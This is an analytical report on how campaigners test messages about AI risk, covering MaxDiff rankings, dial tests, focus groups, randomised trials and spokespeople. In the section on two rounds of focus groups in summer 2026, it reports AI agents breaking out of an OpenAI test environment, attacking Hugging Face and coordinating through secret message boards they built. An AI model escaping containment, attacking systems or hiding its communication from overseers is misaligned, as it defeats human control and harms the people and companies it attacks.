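People asked to rank messages may report their existing concerns instead of how persuasive each message is, just as they may when asked whether they changed their minds. Someone worried about her job may pick the jobs message as most compelling even if reading it made her no more worried. Trippenbach and colleagues offer a similar explanation when they suggest that inflation and living costs helped the jobs messages. Existing concerns can't be the whole explanation, though, because the researchers also cite polls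 in which about 60% of people are concerned about losing control of AI, roughly the share who worry about jobs.

If the ranking does partly measure existing worry, the top theme may suit mobilisation better than persuasion.

### Messages that people rate highly and messages that persuade

Health communication researchers have studied this problem for years, because agencies that make anti-smoking advertisements have to choose between drafts. They distinguish a message's perceived effectiveness, which is how persuasive people say it is, from its actual effectiveness, which is how much it changes attitudes, intentions or behaviour.

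Defenders of the ratings point to the correlation between perceived and actual effectiveness. *The relationship between the perceived and actual effectiveness of persuasive messages* combined 40 results and found a correlation of 0.41 between how effective people thought a message was and their attitude to what it advocated (0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one). *Does perceived message effectiveness cause persuasion or vice versa?* analysed two surveys about messages that use fear, with 202 and 204 people. The results favour the view that people first judge a message effective and are then persuaded by it.

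The correlation of 0.41 is across people, however, and a campaigner needs to compare messages. Suppose two readers see the same two warnings about AI. One is already alarmed, rates both warnings as powerful and signs a petition she would have signed anyway. The other thinks the subject is nonsense, rates both as weak and signs nothing. Ratings and signatures are perfectly correlated, yet neither warning had any effect, and the ratings don't help to choose between them.

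People's ratings of messages are poor predictors of which messages persuade. In 151 pairs of messages with both ratings and measured effects, the higher-rated message was more persuasive in 58% of pairs, which is not significantly better than chance. Across 35 studies, the average correlation between messages' rank by rating and their rank by measured persuasiveness was about −0.05.

There are two reasons to take the ranking test seriously despite this objection. First, many of those pairs were presumably versions of one advertisement with nearly the same effect, so no method could reliably pick the better one. Messages about jobs and extinction are much further apart. Second, experiments usually pay people to read a message to the end, whereas someone scrolling on a phone can leave after three words, so a message that people find uncompelling may lose them before it can persuade them. The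 ranking test didn't show this effect, because its participants weren't free to scroll past.

### What a stronger test would cost

A campaigner could test the same 18 messages in a randomised experiment. Ideally it would record behaviour as well as opinions, but opinions may be enough for choosing between messages. *Persuasive Message Pretesting Using Non-Behavioral Outcomes*, which draws on 317 studies of 22 ways of varying a message, reports that the relative effectiveness of messages is very similar for attitudes, intentions and behaviour. This supports measuring people's intentions after they have read different messages, but not asking them which message would make them act.

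Testing each theme on a separate group takes many more people than MaxDiff. Splitting 1,063 people into seven groups, one for each theme and one that reads nothing, leaves about 150 in each, and a difference of less than about 11 points between two groups could easily be chance. Reliably detecting a 4-point effect would take about 2,400 people per group, or nearly 17,000 in all. MaxDiff gets a clear order from a thousand people because each of them makes 15 sets of choices, which helps to explain its appeal to organisations with small budgets.

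Trippenbach and colleagues compared themes and did not compare messengers. A ranking test could include messengers, for example by pairing six frames with three messengers to fill the 18 places. But a respondent who sees the same sentence from Anna Reid the professor and Anna Reid the mother on one screen will notice what the researchers changed. She may then pick the person she thinks people ought to believe, who may not be the one who persuades her.

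## Dial tests and focus groups

A ranking test shows which message people prefer, but not which sentence persuaded them or put them off. Campaigners use dial tests to find that sentence and focus groups to learn why people reacted to it. An American firm and a British organisation combined these methods to test messages about AI. In both studies, people liked specific rules and doubted warnings about catastrophe. The American firm says the doubts weakened once its script described a real incident.

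### What the line on the graph records

In the 1940s, researchers had radio listeners press buttons as a programme played. *Public Opinion, Thinly Sliced and Served Hot* (2015) recounts how later devices replaced the buttons with a dial on a 9-point or 100-point scale, where the middle is neutral and the ends mean intense approval or disapproval. Online, the dial becomes a slider on the screen. A session usually goes like this:

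1. The research firm writes a script and records it.
2. Participants watch or listen, and move the slider second by second according to how they feel.
3. Software averages everyone's position at each moment and draws the average as a line alongside the recording.
4. The moderator and the client watch the line live, and the moderator asks about its peaks and dips in the discussion that follows.

*Do touch that dial* (Lawson, 2020) gives the main argument for dial tests, which is that people report their reactions as they have them instead of recalling them later.

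The average line from a dial test is hard to interpret. Suppose 20 people hear Anna Reid's message, and the average falls to 35 out of 100 at "These systems could kill every person on Earth". They may be horrified by the prospect, as the campaigner wants, or they may think the claim is absurd. The line would look the same in either case, and also if ten people set their dials to 60 and ten to 10. It also doesn't show whether anyone changed their mind, because people who already agreed with the message raise the average too.

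### Two rounds in the summer of 2026

Engagious, a message-testing firm, ran its AI tests on 28 and 29 July and on 13 and 20 August. In each round, focus groups of conservative men, conservative women, liberal men and liberal women rated a script by dial. The firm's published summary omits who commissioned the work, how many people took part and the dial scores. NPR's *We watched 2 focus groups of Georgia swing voters* (2026) describes two online groups that the firm co-ran in April with 13 people in all. Four groups of that size would make about 26 people a round, half of them conservative.

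The July script argued that people should worry about catastrophe because Elon Musk, Sam Altman and Dario Amodei, who run companies that build the technology, had warned about it. Liberals found this fairly convincing and conservatives didn't. For August the firm replaced the executives' warnings with the story of an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data for other developers.

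In July 2026, AI agents (systems that carry out long tasks on their own) broke out of a closed environment where OpenAI was testing them and hacked Hugging Face. Platformer's *A big week for AI denialism* called it the first publicly known case of an AI system designing and carrying out such an attack by itself. According to The Nation's *Time Has Run Out for AI Risk Deniers*, a fuller report in late August described about 1,200 agents coordinating through secret message boards they had built.

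Engagious says the story had "a sizable persuasive effect". Most participants hadn't heard of the incident, and many were horrified. Future dangers that had sounded like fearmongering in July now seemed plausible to them, and conservatives were grudgingly willing to accept regulation.

This result is worth taking seriously because the firm hadn't expected to need a real example and reports that its first script failed. Most of the August participants were hearing about the attack for the first time, so the script probably influenced their reaction more than news coverage did. But the firm changed more than one thing between the rounds.

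| | July | August |
|---|---|---|
| Case for catastrophic risk | Warnings from Musk, Altman and Amodei | The Hugging Face attack |
| Science fiction | No open acknowledgement | Script admits that the danger sounds like Hollywood |
| Everyday harm | AI makes people dumber | AI is dehumanizing |
| Participants | One set of groups | A new set of groups |

Any of these changes could have made the August groups more receptive. With six or seven people in a group, replacing two stubborn sceptics with two open-minded people could change the whole discussion. The firm suggests that its mention of Hollywood may have led participants to bring up *Terminator* and *2001: A Space Odyssey*, so those remarks are weak evidence of how they would have understood the story unprompted.

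The executives were also messengers. Conservatives may have distrusted Musk, Altman and Amodei, or they may have doubted any prediction of catastrophe, whoever made it. The test can't distinguish between these explanations because the same revision removed the three men and added the attack. The comparison supports only the conclusion that the August audience responded better to its script as a whole than a different audience had to the July script. To isolate the effect of the incident, the firm could have randomly assigned people to scripts that were identical except for that passage.

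The summary also gets the chronology slightly wrong. The firm says the full extent of the incident came to light between its two rounds, but The Nation dates the fuller report to late August, after the second round had ended. *When the sandbox won't hold* (Ramesh, 2026) was already discussing the attack by 24 July, before the first round. Participants were therefore presumably horrified by the earlier, more limited account. Later audiences may know more. Marketplace's *Only in San Francisco* (2026) reported in October that fears about losing control of AI had entered the national conversation.

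Opponents also have an answer to the story. Reboot Democracy's *The Halitosis of Our Times* argues that the incident was a chain of poor human decisions, not a rogue AI escaping. A group that heard the story and then this reply might end up less alarmed. The opposing script that Engagious describes was fairly easy to beat because it relied on promised benefits, such as better health, more food and a patient tutor for every child, and participants didn't believe many of them. Amodei, quoted by Willison (2026), likewise says that most people find the promise that AI will cure cancer deceptive.

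### The order of the message and the appeal of specific rules

Engagious recommends a message in four steps:

1. Begin with current problems: jobs, data centres, harm to children, dehumanization and privacy.
2. Move to emerging problems, with Hugging Face as the example.
3. Then raise future ones: people causing a catastrophe with AI, people using it to control others, and AI itself threatening humans.
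4. End with government action, because the leading companies don't take safety seriously enough.

The last step contains six rules. The Department of Energy would test AI systems for risks, and companies would have to report worrying incidents and be able to switch their systems off in a crisis. The United States would tighten export controls on AI chips, states could pass safety laws if Congress did nothing, and citizens would have more say over data centres.

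Before the test, the firm already believed that talking about present-day concerns first would earn the credibility needed to raise catastrophic ones. That is plausible, but the summary describes no script that used a different order, so the test shows only that this order can work.

Conservatives liked the specific rules better than "more regulation", a phrase that brought out their mistrust of bureaucracy. Liberals also liked the rules, but some expected companies to flout them or government to enforce them badly, and one woman asked, "Who's regulating the regulators?" Some conservative men worried that regulation at home would leave China unconstrained, and most of them supported a binding international agreement. In Engagious' May groups, before the attack, many swing voters had similarly agreed with a man who wanted world leaders to regulate AI together (Michigan Public, 2026).

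One result from July was that participants supported the six rules whether or not they worried about catastrophic risk. If that holds more widely, a campaign that wants only those rules may gain little by convincing people that AI could kill them. Warning about catastrophe might still affect how much people care about the issue or whether they act on it, which the firm's summary doesn't cover.

### Five messages in Britain

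*The UK AI Compass* (Stone, 2026) reports a much larger dial test by Diffusion, the research organisation Stone directs. YouGov surveyed 2,911 British adults between 27 November and 19 December 2025. Weighting reduced this to an effective sample of 2,774, since Stone gave no weight to people who wouldn't state their ethnicity or education. The Minderoo Foundation funded the work and, according to Stone, had no role in the design or conclusions.

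Respondents heard recordings of five messages in random order. The slider started at 50, and they had to move it at least once every two seconds. After each message they also rated how persuasive it was.

| Message | Dial after 10 seconds | Dial at the end | Rating afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copyright: make AI companies get artists' consent and pay them | 61.8 | 73 to 76, depending on the group | 75.4 |
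| Regulator: let an independent body test and switch off unsafe systems | 61.4 | 72.2 | 72.7 |
| Workers: give workers and unions a seat at the table | 61.9 | 68.8 | 72.2 |
| Long-term: keep AI under human control | 53.9 | 66.1 | 70.4 |
| Innovation: support growth, with rules for the worst risks | 62.5 | 68.7 | 67.1 |

Stone's recommendations quote the figures in the last column as dial scores, but they come from the separate rating. The difference matters most for the innovation message, which did best in the first ten seconds and worst afterwards. People who were worried about AI lowered their scores for it once they had time to think, while the group most optimistic about AI raised theirs.

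The long-term message is the closest to the extinction frame. It warns of bioweapons, terrorism and systems that people can't control, but never mentions extinction. Stone calls it "the argument people do not engage with", which seems too strong, since its final rating is only 1.8 points below the workers message. On the dial it was already well behind the others at ten seconds, before it mentioned any catastrophes. Listeners had heard little more than that AI is the most powerful technology in history and that nobody is overseeing it. The other four messages opened with something familiar, such as railways, artists, factory workers or faster health care. From ten seconds to the end, the long-term message gained 12 points, against 11 for the regulator, 7 for workers and 6 for innovation, although a message that starts lower has more room to rise. A better opening might have closed much of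 the gap.

Some evidence also supports Stone. In the reflection period after the recording, the average for this message fell just below neutral, to 49.7, and no other message's did. This is hard to reconcile with the 70.4 that the same people gave it when asked.

Stone also interprets low dial scores differently from message to message. He takes them as a sign of sharper concern in the regulator message and of less concern in the long-term message. When two groups fell below 50 as the workers message described corporations replacing British staff, he says they were rejecting the prospect, not the message. Each reading is possible, but choosing among them after seeing the scores makes it easy to support any conclusion.

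He concludes that messages do best when they name who is responsible, describe a concrete harm and offer a clear remedy. Engagious' experience with specific rules fits the point about remedies. But the five messages differed in both subject and structure, so we can't tell from their scores which one made the difference.

### Where the dial and the A/B tests part ways

Most of what Stone calls A/B tests are before-and-after comparisons, not the simple randomised experiments the term normally refers to. The survey asked the same people the same question twice, the second time after showing them information about how favourably people view AI companies. The change could therefore come from anything in a very long questionnaire about AI, or from undecided people finally choosing a side.

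On all six policy choices, people leaned further towards regulation the second time. The largest shift was on copyright, where the lead for protecting creators grew from 42 to 52 points. The copyright message also ranked first in the ratings. None of the six choices was directly about losing control of AI, so these results don't establish how well the long-term message worked.

The clearest disagreement concerns a group that Stone calls the Uncertain Middle, about 11% of the public, whose views on AI are unsettled. They gave all five messages low ratings, between 59.6 and 66.0, and he concludes that none reached them. But when they were asked again how important it is for a person to oversee decisions that affect others, their net score rose by 16 points, more than any other group's. They started lowest, so they had the most room to move, but their low ratings don't show that their opinions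 are fixed.

One comparison was properly randomised. Respondents said how important it was for the government to create strong laws on AI. One version of the question added "rather than relying on technology from the United States", and another added "before China does". The American wording raised the result by 10 points nationally and the Chinese wording by 2. This agrees with the dial test in one respect, since the copyright message, which did best, was the only one to blame American firms. But the added words change the question as well as the frame, because someone who doesn't care much about AI safety may still want Britain to depend less on American technology. Results for smaller groups are also unreliable. The Chinese wording lowered the Uncertain Middle's score by 16 points, but only about 100 of them saw each version, so even a 20-point difference could be chance.

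Stone also compared two arguments against "billionaires and wealthy corporations" with a case for supporting innovation. One argument was that they were enriching themselves at the expense of jobs and wages, and the other was that they were taking control of people's lives. He writes that the second did slightly better among the most populist groups, but in his chart the group he calls Alarmed Populists preferred the first, by 91% to 85%.

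### Small rooms

In April 2026, Stone moderated five two-hour online focus groups with 48 people in total, each paid £50. Participants rejected the idea of losing control of AI more bluntly than the dial scores suggest. One woman called it "scaremongering" and compared it to fears that computers would fail in 2000. Another said you could just pull the plug, and a third found it silly to imagine people as prisoners of AI.

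All three were in the same session, where each could hear the others. Once one person has called a fear silly, it is harder for others to admit to it, and a moderator's tone can have the same effect. Stone also recruited most of the groups by outlook, so people with similar views sat together, as they did in Engagious' groups. This makes people more comfortable but probably also more likely to agree. The groups met three months before the Hugging Face attack, which partly answers the objection about the plug.

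Groups in both studies also identified weak passages in the messages. Engagious learned that "AI is making people dumber" didn't work because AI users didn't think it was happening to them. In Britain, the workers message opened by praising those who had built the country on factory floors and docks, and dial ratings rose 12 points in ten seconds. Professionals in later groups disliked the same passage. One said it was written about people like her and not for them, and an employment lawyer suggested replacing it with workers in call centres, hospitals, warehouses and classrooms. A researcher could now test the lawyer's version against the original on thousands of people, which would be more useful than counting how many in the room agreed with the suggestion.

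In *Bringing a Survey to a Gun Fight*, Shenker-Osorio, a political messaging consultant, argues that tests measure reactions only in artificial settings, and that people are moved more by what friends, family and trusted messengers keep repeating. None of the 48 participants in Stone's focus groups could name a credible British voice on AI, which suggests that British campaigners lack such messengers. Stone recommends paying for a roster of popular ones with reach like that of the broadcaster David Attenborough. His dial test compared what the messages said, not who said it, so it offers no evidence on whether such voices would persuade anyone.

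## Randomised experiments comparing kinds of harm

Dial tests and ranking tests record how people react to warnings about AI. Finding out which warning changes the most takes a randomised experiment.

The results of these experiments are less clear-cut than those of the ranking test. In a British trial, reading about environmental harm made people most willing to act and reading about extinction made them least willing. In a study of three countries, a pessimistic statement about AI and jobs made people want politicians to intervene, but political statements on the subject tended to make people less willing to sign a petition. Both studies offered participants a real petition, so they provide evidence on whether messages lead people to act as well as whether they change views.

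### A British trial that put the environment first

In a preregistered trial from March 2026, Social Change Lab randomly assigned 3,467 British adults to read about different harms from AI, then measured how willing they were to act. The lab reportedly summarised the results on an index from 0 to 100, on which environmental harm scored 100, job loss 58, harm to relationships 38 and human extinction 14. Over a quarter of the participants reportedly signed a petition for AI regulation.

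Other evidence makes the result for the environment plausible. Brodeur, of the University of Ottawa, and colleagues found in an online experiment that negative messages about AI and the environment raised support for regulation. Transformer's *Scream if you want to move slower!* describes a march past the London offices of AI companies in late February 2026, with about 300 people at its peak. PauseAI, a group that wants to halt the development of the most advanced AI, helped organise it. The group's leaders spoke about existential risk, but the marchers often brought up data centres and water use. They weren't a cross-section of the public, because a group coordinating protests against data centres that same weekend had backed the march.

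The petition figure is a total for everyone in the trial, including people who would have signed without reading a message, so it doesn't show that the messages produced signatures.

### What a score of 14 can mean

A top score of exactly 100 is a sign that somebody rescaled the results, since no message makes every reader willing to act. A common method is to give the best message 100 and score the others in proportion. Suppose Social Change Lab did this, and its index measures how much each message raised willingness to act compared with reading nothing. The gains in the last two columns below are invented, and either column would produce exactly the index the lab reported.

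| Harm | Index | Gain if the best message adds 5 points | Gain if the best message adds 20 points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Environment | 100 | 5.0 | 20.0 |
| Jobs | 58 | 2.9 | 11.6 |
| Relationships | 38 | 1.9 | 7.6 |
| Extinction | 14 | 0.7 | 2.8 |

The index can't show whether the environmental message beat the extinction message by 4 points or by 17. A campaigner with other reasons to talk about extinction might go ahead despite a 4-point gap, but she would need very good reasons to do so if the gap were 17 points.

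She would also need to know what zero stands for. If it is the willingness of people who read no message, a score of 14 means the extinction message raised willingness slightly. If it is the worst possible result, the message might have had no effect or might have lowered willingness. Some indexes give the worst message zero and the best 100. Extinction came last and still scored 14, so the lab can't have scaled a single measure this way. It could have scaled several measures this way and averaged them, but then extinction must have beaten another harm on at least one of them.

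Readers who score low on willingness to act may also believe the warning but see nothing useful to do about it. In experiments on about 10,800 people, the political scientists Hoes and Gilardi found that messages about existential risk raised concern about catastrophe.

### How many people a comparison needs

Whether the gaps between the harms are real depends on how many people read about each one. The standard formula for the number of people needed in each group is:

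n = 2 × 7.84 × p(1 − p) ÷ d²

Here p is the share of people who say yes or sign, and d is the gap between two groups that the researchers want to detect, both as fractions. The term p(1 − p) measures how much individual answers vary, and it is largest when people split evenly. The 2 is there because chance affects both groups.

The 7.84 is (1.96 + 0.84)². The 1.96 gives researchers a 5% chance of wrongly declaring a difference between two messages that work equally well, and the 0.84 gives them an 80% chance of detecting a true difference of size d.

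To detect a gap of 3 percentage points on a question that splits people evenly:

1. p is 0.5, so p(1 − p) is 0.25.
2. 2 × 7.84 × 0.25 = 3.92.
3. d is 0.03, so d² is 0.0009.
4. 3.92 ÷ 0.0009 is about 4,360 people in each group.

Because the formula squares the gap, halving it quadruples the number of people. Detecting 1.5 points would take about 17,400 in each group.

In its proposal on Manifund, Social Change Lab budgeted for about 1,600 participants and eight conditions, which is at most 200 people in each group. An experiment of that size could reliably detect only a gap of 14 points. The lab recruited more than twice as many people for the British trial. If it kept the eight groups and made them equal, each had about 433 people, and turning the formula round gives:

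d = √(3.92 ÷ 433) = 0.095, or about 9.5 points

The figure would be about 8 points with six groups and nearly 11 with ten. For the petition, which about a quarter of people signed, with eight groups the trial could reliably detect a gap of about 8 points, such as 25% versus 33%. If the true gap were 7 points on an evenly split question, the trial would find a statistically significant difference only about half the time.

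Experiments may be able to detect smaller differences in willingness to act, because researchers usually measure it on a scale, and scores on a scale vary less than yes-or-no answers. If willingness ran from 0 to 100 and people typically fell 25 points from the average, an experiment with eight groups of 433 people could reliably detect a gap of about 5 points. That would be enough to tell the effects of the environment and extinction frames apart if the true gains were like those in the table's last column, but not if they were like those in the column before it.

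The ranking is less certain in the middle than at the ends. On the index, the environment leads extinction by 86 points and jobs lead relationships by 20. If the 86-point lead reflects a real gap of 10 points in willingness, the 20-point lead reflects a gap of about 2, which a trial of this size would usually miss. It is therefore fairly safe to conclude that the environment mobilises people more than extinction does, but not that jobs mobilise them more than relationships do.

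Chance also produces rankings. If all eight messages worked equally well and each person had a 25% chance of signing the petition, the group with the most signatures would still beat the group with the fewest by about 6 points on average. Eight groups also form 28 pairs, and one or two of those would probably pass the usual significance test by luck. Preregistration guards against this if the lab named in advance the comparisons it cared about.

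### Anger

Anger was reportedly the only emotion that predicted action in the British trial. This finding is weaker than the trial's ranking of harms because the lab randomly assigned texts, not emotions. Someone already angry at technology companies may report anger and sign the petition whichever text they read, so anger could predict signing even if the text caused neither.

The claim that only one emotion mattered is also uncertain. People who are angry about a harm are often also afraid of it. When researchers analyse several overlapping emotions together, the effect tends to be attributed to the one most closely linked to action, and the others can look irrelevant even if they matter.

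People were also reportedly more willing to act on a harm that is happening now, and on one that threatens people they feel responsible for. Both findings are plausible, but environmental harm is already happening and extinction isn't, so the messages differed in both subject and timing. The lab could have separated the two by writing two messages about extinction, one putting the danger five years away and the other fifty. It could test anger in the same way, with two accounts of one data centre, one of which adds that the company hid the effect on local water.

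The ranking may also become outdated quickly. During the trial, a scandal broke over people using Grok, Elon Musk's chatbot, to make fake nude images of real people. In the week the scandal peaked, participants reportedly expressed much more anger about child safety in their written answers.

### What a warning about jobs changed, and what it left alone

Battiston, Boffa and colleagues (2026), in *Why Artificial Intelligence is not a Salient Issue*, studied only AI's effect on work, with much larger groups. Their preregistered experiment surveyed 11,418 people in the United States, Germany and Italy in late 2024. They published the results as a discussion paper, which had not yet been peer reviewed for a journal.

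Each participant either went into a comparison group or read one of three statements, each three paragraphs long. The researchers presented each as a fictitious political statement so that nobody would mistake it for a real leader's speech.

- The optimistic statement predicted higher productivity and new jobs, and promised policies to promote AI and automation.
- The pessimistic statement predicted fewer jobs and worse working conditions, and promised to protect workers.
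- The balanced statement called the future uncertain, mentioned both possibilities and promised both kinds of policy.

In the comparison group, 66% expected AI to reduce the number of jobs and 24% expected it to increase them. Few people knew much about the technology, and only 24% correctly picked prediction as the way chatbots such as ChatGPT work.

In the comparison group, 64% wanted politicians to intervene. The researchers also asked participants to write their arguments for or against intervention. The table shows the percentage-point change each statement produced.

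| Statement | Wants politicians to intervene | Mentions job losses |
|---|---|---|
| Optimistic | −2.6 | −2.9 |
| Balanced | +4.0 | +5.5 |
| Pessimistic | +6.7 | +12.1 |

The intervention column is better evidence of persuasion. Someone who has just read three paragraphs about job losses can easily recall the phrase when a researcher asks for an argument, so part of the 12 points may be repetition.

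The statements did less to change which policies people preferred. Asked to choose from a list, people who had read any statement, even the optimistic one, were somewhat more likely to choose redistribution (such as a higher minimum wage), education or constraints on big technology companies. The three statements had similar effects, and only the increase for redistribution was clearly larger than chance would produce. For these policies, raising the subject of AI and work seems to have mattered more than whether the statement was optimistic. But support for a tax on robots was higher after the pessimistic statement than after the optimistic one. The optimistic and balanced statements raised support for innovation tax credits by 3.3 and 3.6 points.

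Battiston and colleagues also found that people with a favourable view of the technology moved more when they read the pessimistic statement, and those with an unfavourable view moved more when they read the optimistic one. This is good for campaigners, because a message can influence people who disagree with it. But it also means that a warning about job losses would have the most effect on a minority, since most people already expect them.

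### From saying yes to signing

The researchers then offered a choice of three petitions that matched the statements. In the comparison group, 45% were willing to sign one. Willingness was about 3 percentage points lower among people who had read the optimistic or the balanced statement. The paper's title, "Politicizing AI Reduces Mobilization Potential", is broader than this finding, which the introduction describes as an effect of the non-pessimistic statements.

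A drop of 3 points is about the smallest the study could reliably detect. The comparison group had 3,304 people, which leaves about 2,700 for each statement if the researchers split the rest evenly. With groups of that size, they could reliably detect a gap of about 3.6 points for one statement, or about 3 points for two combined. They were right to examine such a small change, but a repeat study could easily find a drop of 1 point or 5.

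When the survey ended, participants could follow a link to their chosen petition on Change.org. About 43% of the whole sample had said they would sign, but only about 3% did. With so few signatures, the experiment could reliably detect a statement's effect on actual signing only if the statement raised the rate from 3% to a little over 4%, or about 40% more signatures. It would probably have missed a statement that produced 10% more.

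Battiston and colleagues calculate that 3% of the population would be 6.8 million signatures in the United States. Getting that many would require every American to receive the same petition at the end of a survey and respond as the participants did, but most people would never see the link outside a survey.

Differences between the trials, rather than better messages, probably explain most of the gap between this 3% and the quarter of participants who signed in Britain. Some people won't make the effort to follow a link to another website at the end of a survey. The British trial also took place about a year later and used a different petition. Signing rates are comparable only between groups offered the same petition in the same place.

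Similar shares of the comparison group chose the pessimistic petition (17%) and the balanced one (16%). Among everyone who actually signed a petition, 52% signed the balanced one, 36% the pessimistic one and 12% the optimistic one. These percentages are based on only about 340 people, but the balanced petition's lead among signers doesn't fit well with the idea that anger is what gets people to act.

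The experiment can't show whether politics made people less willing to sign, because each statement combined a prediction, a promise and a politician's voice, and any of the three could have been the cause. The researchers could have isolated the politician's effect by giving another group the same paragraphs under an economist's name. Readers may also have felt that a petition was unnecessary because a leader had promised to deal with the problem, but the study didn't test this.

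A warning about one's own job might also work differently from a warning about jobs in general. Battiston and colleagues describe an experiment by Anelli and colleagues in which workers watched a video of AI doing the main task of their own occupation. The video changed support for restrictive policies such as AI regulation and a tax on automation, but not for ordinary redistribution. Battiston and colleagues also cite Borwein and colleagues, who found that automation and AI do less than offshoring to win support for candidates who promise to protect workers.

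### Twelve ways to describe one harm

Experiments that compare harms also partly test wording. Researchers can judge how much the wording matters by keeping the harm the same and varying everything else. FrameWorks Institute, an American non-profit that studies how to talk about social problems, did this for bias, meaning AI that treats some groups unfairly because its data or designers were biased.

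The methods supplement to FrameWorks Institute's *Framing the Social Implications of AI* (2026) describes three online experiments with 7,867 American adults in total. In each, some people read nothing and the rest read a short message, which stayed on screen for at least 30 seconds. Everyone then answered questions about bias in AI, their support for policies, and their confidence that government, companies or society could reduce bias.

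The second experiment compared 12 messages, some of which were nearly identical. One begins with the statement that society has a collective responsibility to make sure that AI benefits the public, and in another the government has that responsibility. Three more appeal to fairness, rights and justice respectively, in otherwise similar words. A difference between two messages like these would be easier to interpret than a difference between the messages about jobs and extinction, which share almost no sentences.

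But all 12 messages also say that AI harms Black, Brown and low-income communities most, so the experiment can't show whether naming those communities raises or lowers support.

The experiment split 2,931 people across 12 messages and a comparison group, leaving about 225 in each. For a yes-or-no question, groups of that size could reliably show a gap of 13 points or more. FrameWorks Institute instead combined several questions into a score from 0 to 100. If people typically fell 20 points either side of the average, the smallest gap the experiment could reliably detect would be about 5 points. Messages in the other experiments moved opinions by only a few points, so this one could miss a real effect of that size.

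The opposite problem is finding effects that don't exist. With 12 messages and about seven outcome scores, the researchers would make about 84 comparisons with the group that read nothing. If no message had any effect, about four comparisons would still pass the 5% significance threshold by chance. About eight would pass the looser 10% threshold that FrameWorks Institute also considers. It rarely bases recommendations on the looser results alone, which is sensible, but it uses them to look for broader patterns.

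Its measure of salience was also narrow, because participants ranked bias in AI only against five other problems with technology, such as online harassment and internet addiction. A message could lift bias to the top of that list without making anyone care about it more than about problems outside technology, like the price of groceries.

The experiments' age is another limitation. According to the supplement, they ran between July 2022 and March 2023. ChatGPT came out in November 2022, so for the earliest participants AI meant software that sorts spam or predicts crime. The dates are not entirely reliable, because the supplement also lists discussion groups from August 2023 among the sources used to refine the messages for these surveys.

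In its report, the FrameWorks Institute recommends moving away from narratives about corporate interests and inevitable harm, and talking about how people can design AI to reduce bias. That may be good advice for campaigners on bias, but the experiments don't show whether it holds for extinction, job loss or chatbots that harm children, because none of the messages concerned those subjects.

### Why jobs came first in one test and lower in another

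In the ranking test by Trippenbach and colleagues, Americans found messages about jobs the most compelling of six themes. In the British trial, jobs scored 58 out of 100, well behind the environment, which came first. These results mostly don't conflict, because the ranking test had no messages about the environment. Jobs and extinction are the only two themes that clearly appear in both studies, and jobs did better than extinction in each.

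The two studies also asked different questions. Trippenbach and colleagues asked which message was most compelling, while Social Change Lab asked people what they were willing to do. The answers might well differ on jobs, since people in Trippenbach and colleagues' focus groups saw protecting their jobs as their own responsibility. Someone with that attitude could rank the jobs message first and then decline to sign anything. Battiston and colleagues' results fit this too, since a pessimistic statement about jobs made more people want political action, but political statements overall did not increase mobilisation.

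The country and the date may explain some of the gap. Trippenbach and colleagues suggested that worry about inflation and living costs had helped the jobs messages, and Americans in October 2025 may have felt that worry differently from British people a few months later. Measuring how much each difference matters would require running both kinds of test on the same people with the same texts.

Harm to children, which came second in the ranking test, is harder to assess. The British score of 38 is for harm to relationships, such as people turning to AI companions instead of one another. A message about a chatbot harming a child would share that subject but might produce a very different reaction, which none of the four scores measures.

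The evidence on security is just as indirect. Social Change Lab's proposal listed AI warfare among the harms to test. Transformer reports that, in research by the lab, autonomous weapons were the issue most likely to make the public see AI as a threat, but it doesn't identify the study. If it is the same trial, the harm that most alarmed people was not the one that most moved them to act. Diffusion's *UK AI Compass Report* describes rivalry with China as a theme that polarises British people. The randomised experiment behind that judgement compared mentions of China with mentions of American technology, and didn't include extinction.

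A single experiment could settle most of this by randomly assigning people to read about the environment, jobs, harm to a child or extinction, or to read nothing, and then offering them all the same petition. If a quarter of people would sign anyway, the formula gives about 1,840 people per group to detect a gain of 4 percentage points. The total of about 9,200 is fewer than Battiston and colleagues recruited.

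## Scientists, parents, veterans, clergy and technologists as spokespeople

Battiston and colleagues and the FrameWorks Institute varied the content of messages about AI but not the speaker. There is much less evidence on the speaker's effect, and most of it comes from polls about whom people trust. Those polls may be poor predictors of who persuades people. In a 2025 American experiment, a message about AI had nearly the same effect whether it came from a scientist or a news article, although participants said they trusted scientists far more.

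### Why the speaker might matter

There are four common reasons to expect an audience to respond differently to the same words depending on whether Anna Reid is introduced as a professor or as a mother of two.

People may be more likely to believe a speaker who seems to know the subject. This would favour a professor when the message is about how AI systems work, and a veteran when it is about weapons. It would favour a mother only if a chatbot had harmed her own child, because she would then know something a professor doesn't.

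People also consider what the speaker stands to gain. Executives sell AI, so an audience may discount what they say about it. A scientist whose laboratory takes money from AI companies has the same problem to a lesser degree, while a parent who has lost a child has little obvious reason to mislead anyone.

Or people may listen to speakers who seem to share their values. *The (im-)moral scientist?*, a study of how people judge scientists, cites research in which people put more trust in scientific findings that fitted their moral values. *Public perception of scientists* notes that conservative Americans view scientific research positively but the scientific community negatively. A pastor with no knowledge of computers might do better with that audience than Dr Reid.

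Finally, a warning may be more believable when it goes against the speaker's interests. An executive who says his product could kill people seems to be talking down his own company, and an engineer who resigns to say so gives up her salary. But this works only if the audience believes the warning goes against the speaker's interests. Someone who thinks frightening claims help sell AI by making it look powerful will hear the executive's warning as an advertisement.

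Applied to five kinds of spokesperson, these reasons give the following predictions, which are not results.

| Spokesperson | Expertise | Motive | Shared identity | Speaking against own interest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scientist | High on how AI works | Good, unless AI companies fund the work | Weak with people who dislike universities | Some, if the rules would limit the scientist's own field |
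| Bereaved parent | High on one harm, low on others | Good | Strong with other parents | None |
| Veteran | High on weapons and war | Good | Strong with military families | Some, if asking for limits on weapons |
| Member of the clergy | High on moral questions, low on technology | Depends on the audience's view of religion | Strong within the same faith | None |
| AI executive | High | Poor | Weak | Strong or absent, depending on what people think the executive wants |

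How well many of these messengers work depends on the harm being discussed. A mother may be the best person to describe what a chatbot did to her daughter but a poor choice to explain how an AI system could escape human control. If so, no messenger is best for every frame, and campaigners have to match the messenger to the frame.

### A scientist and a news article

Brodeur, Cook and Valenta (2025), in *Perceptions of Artificial Intelligence and Environmental Sustainability*, ran a preregistered experiment that randomised both what a message said and where it came from. They recruited American adults through Prolific, a website that pays research participants, and kept 2,142 after removing those who rushed or failed an attention check.

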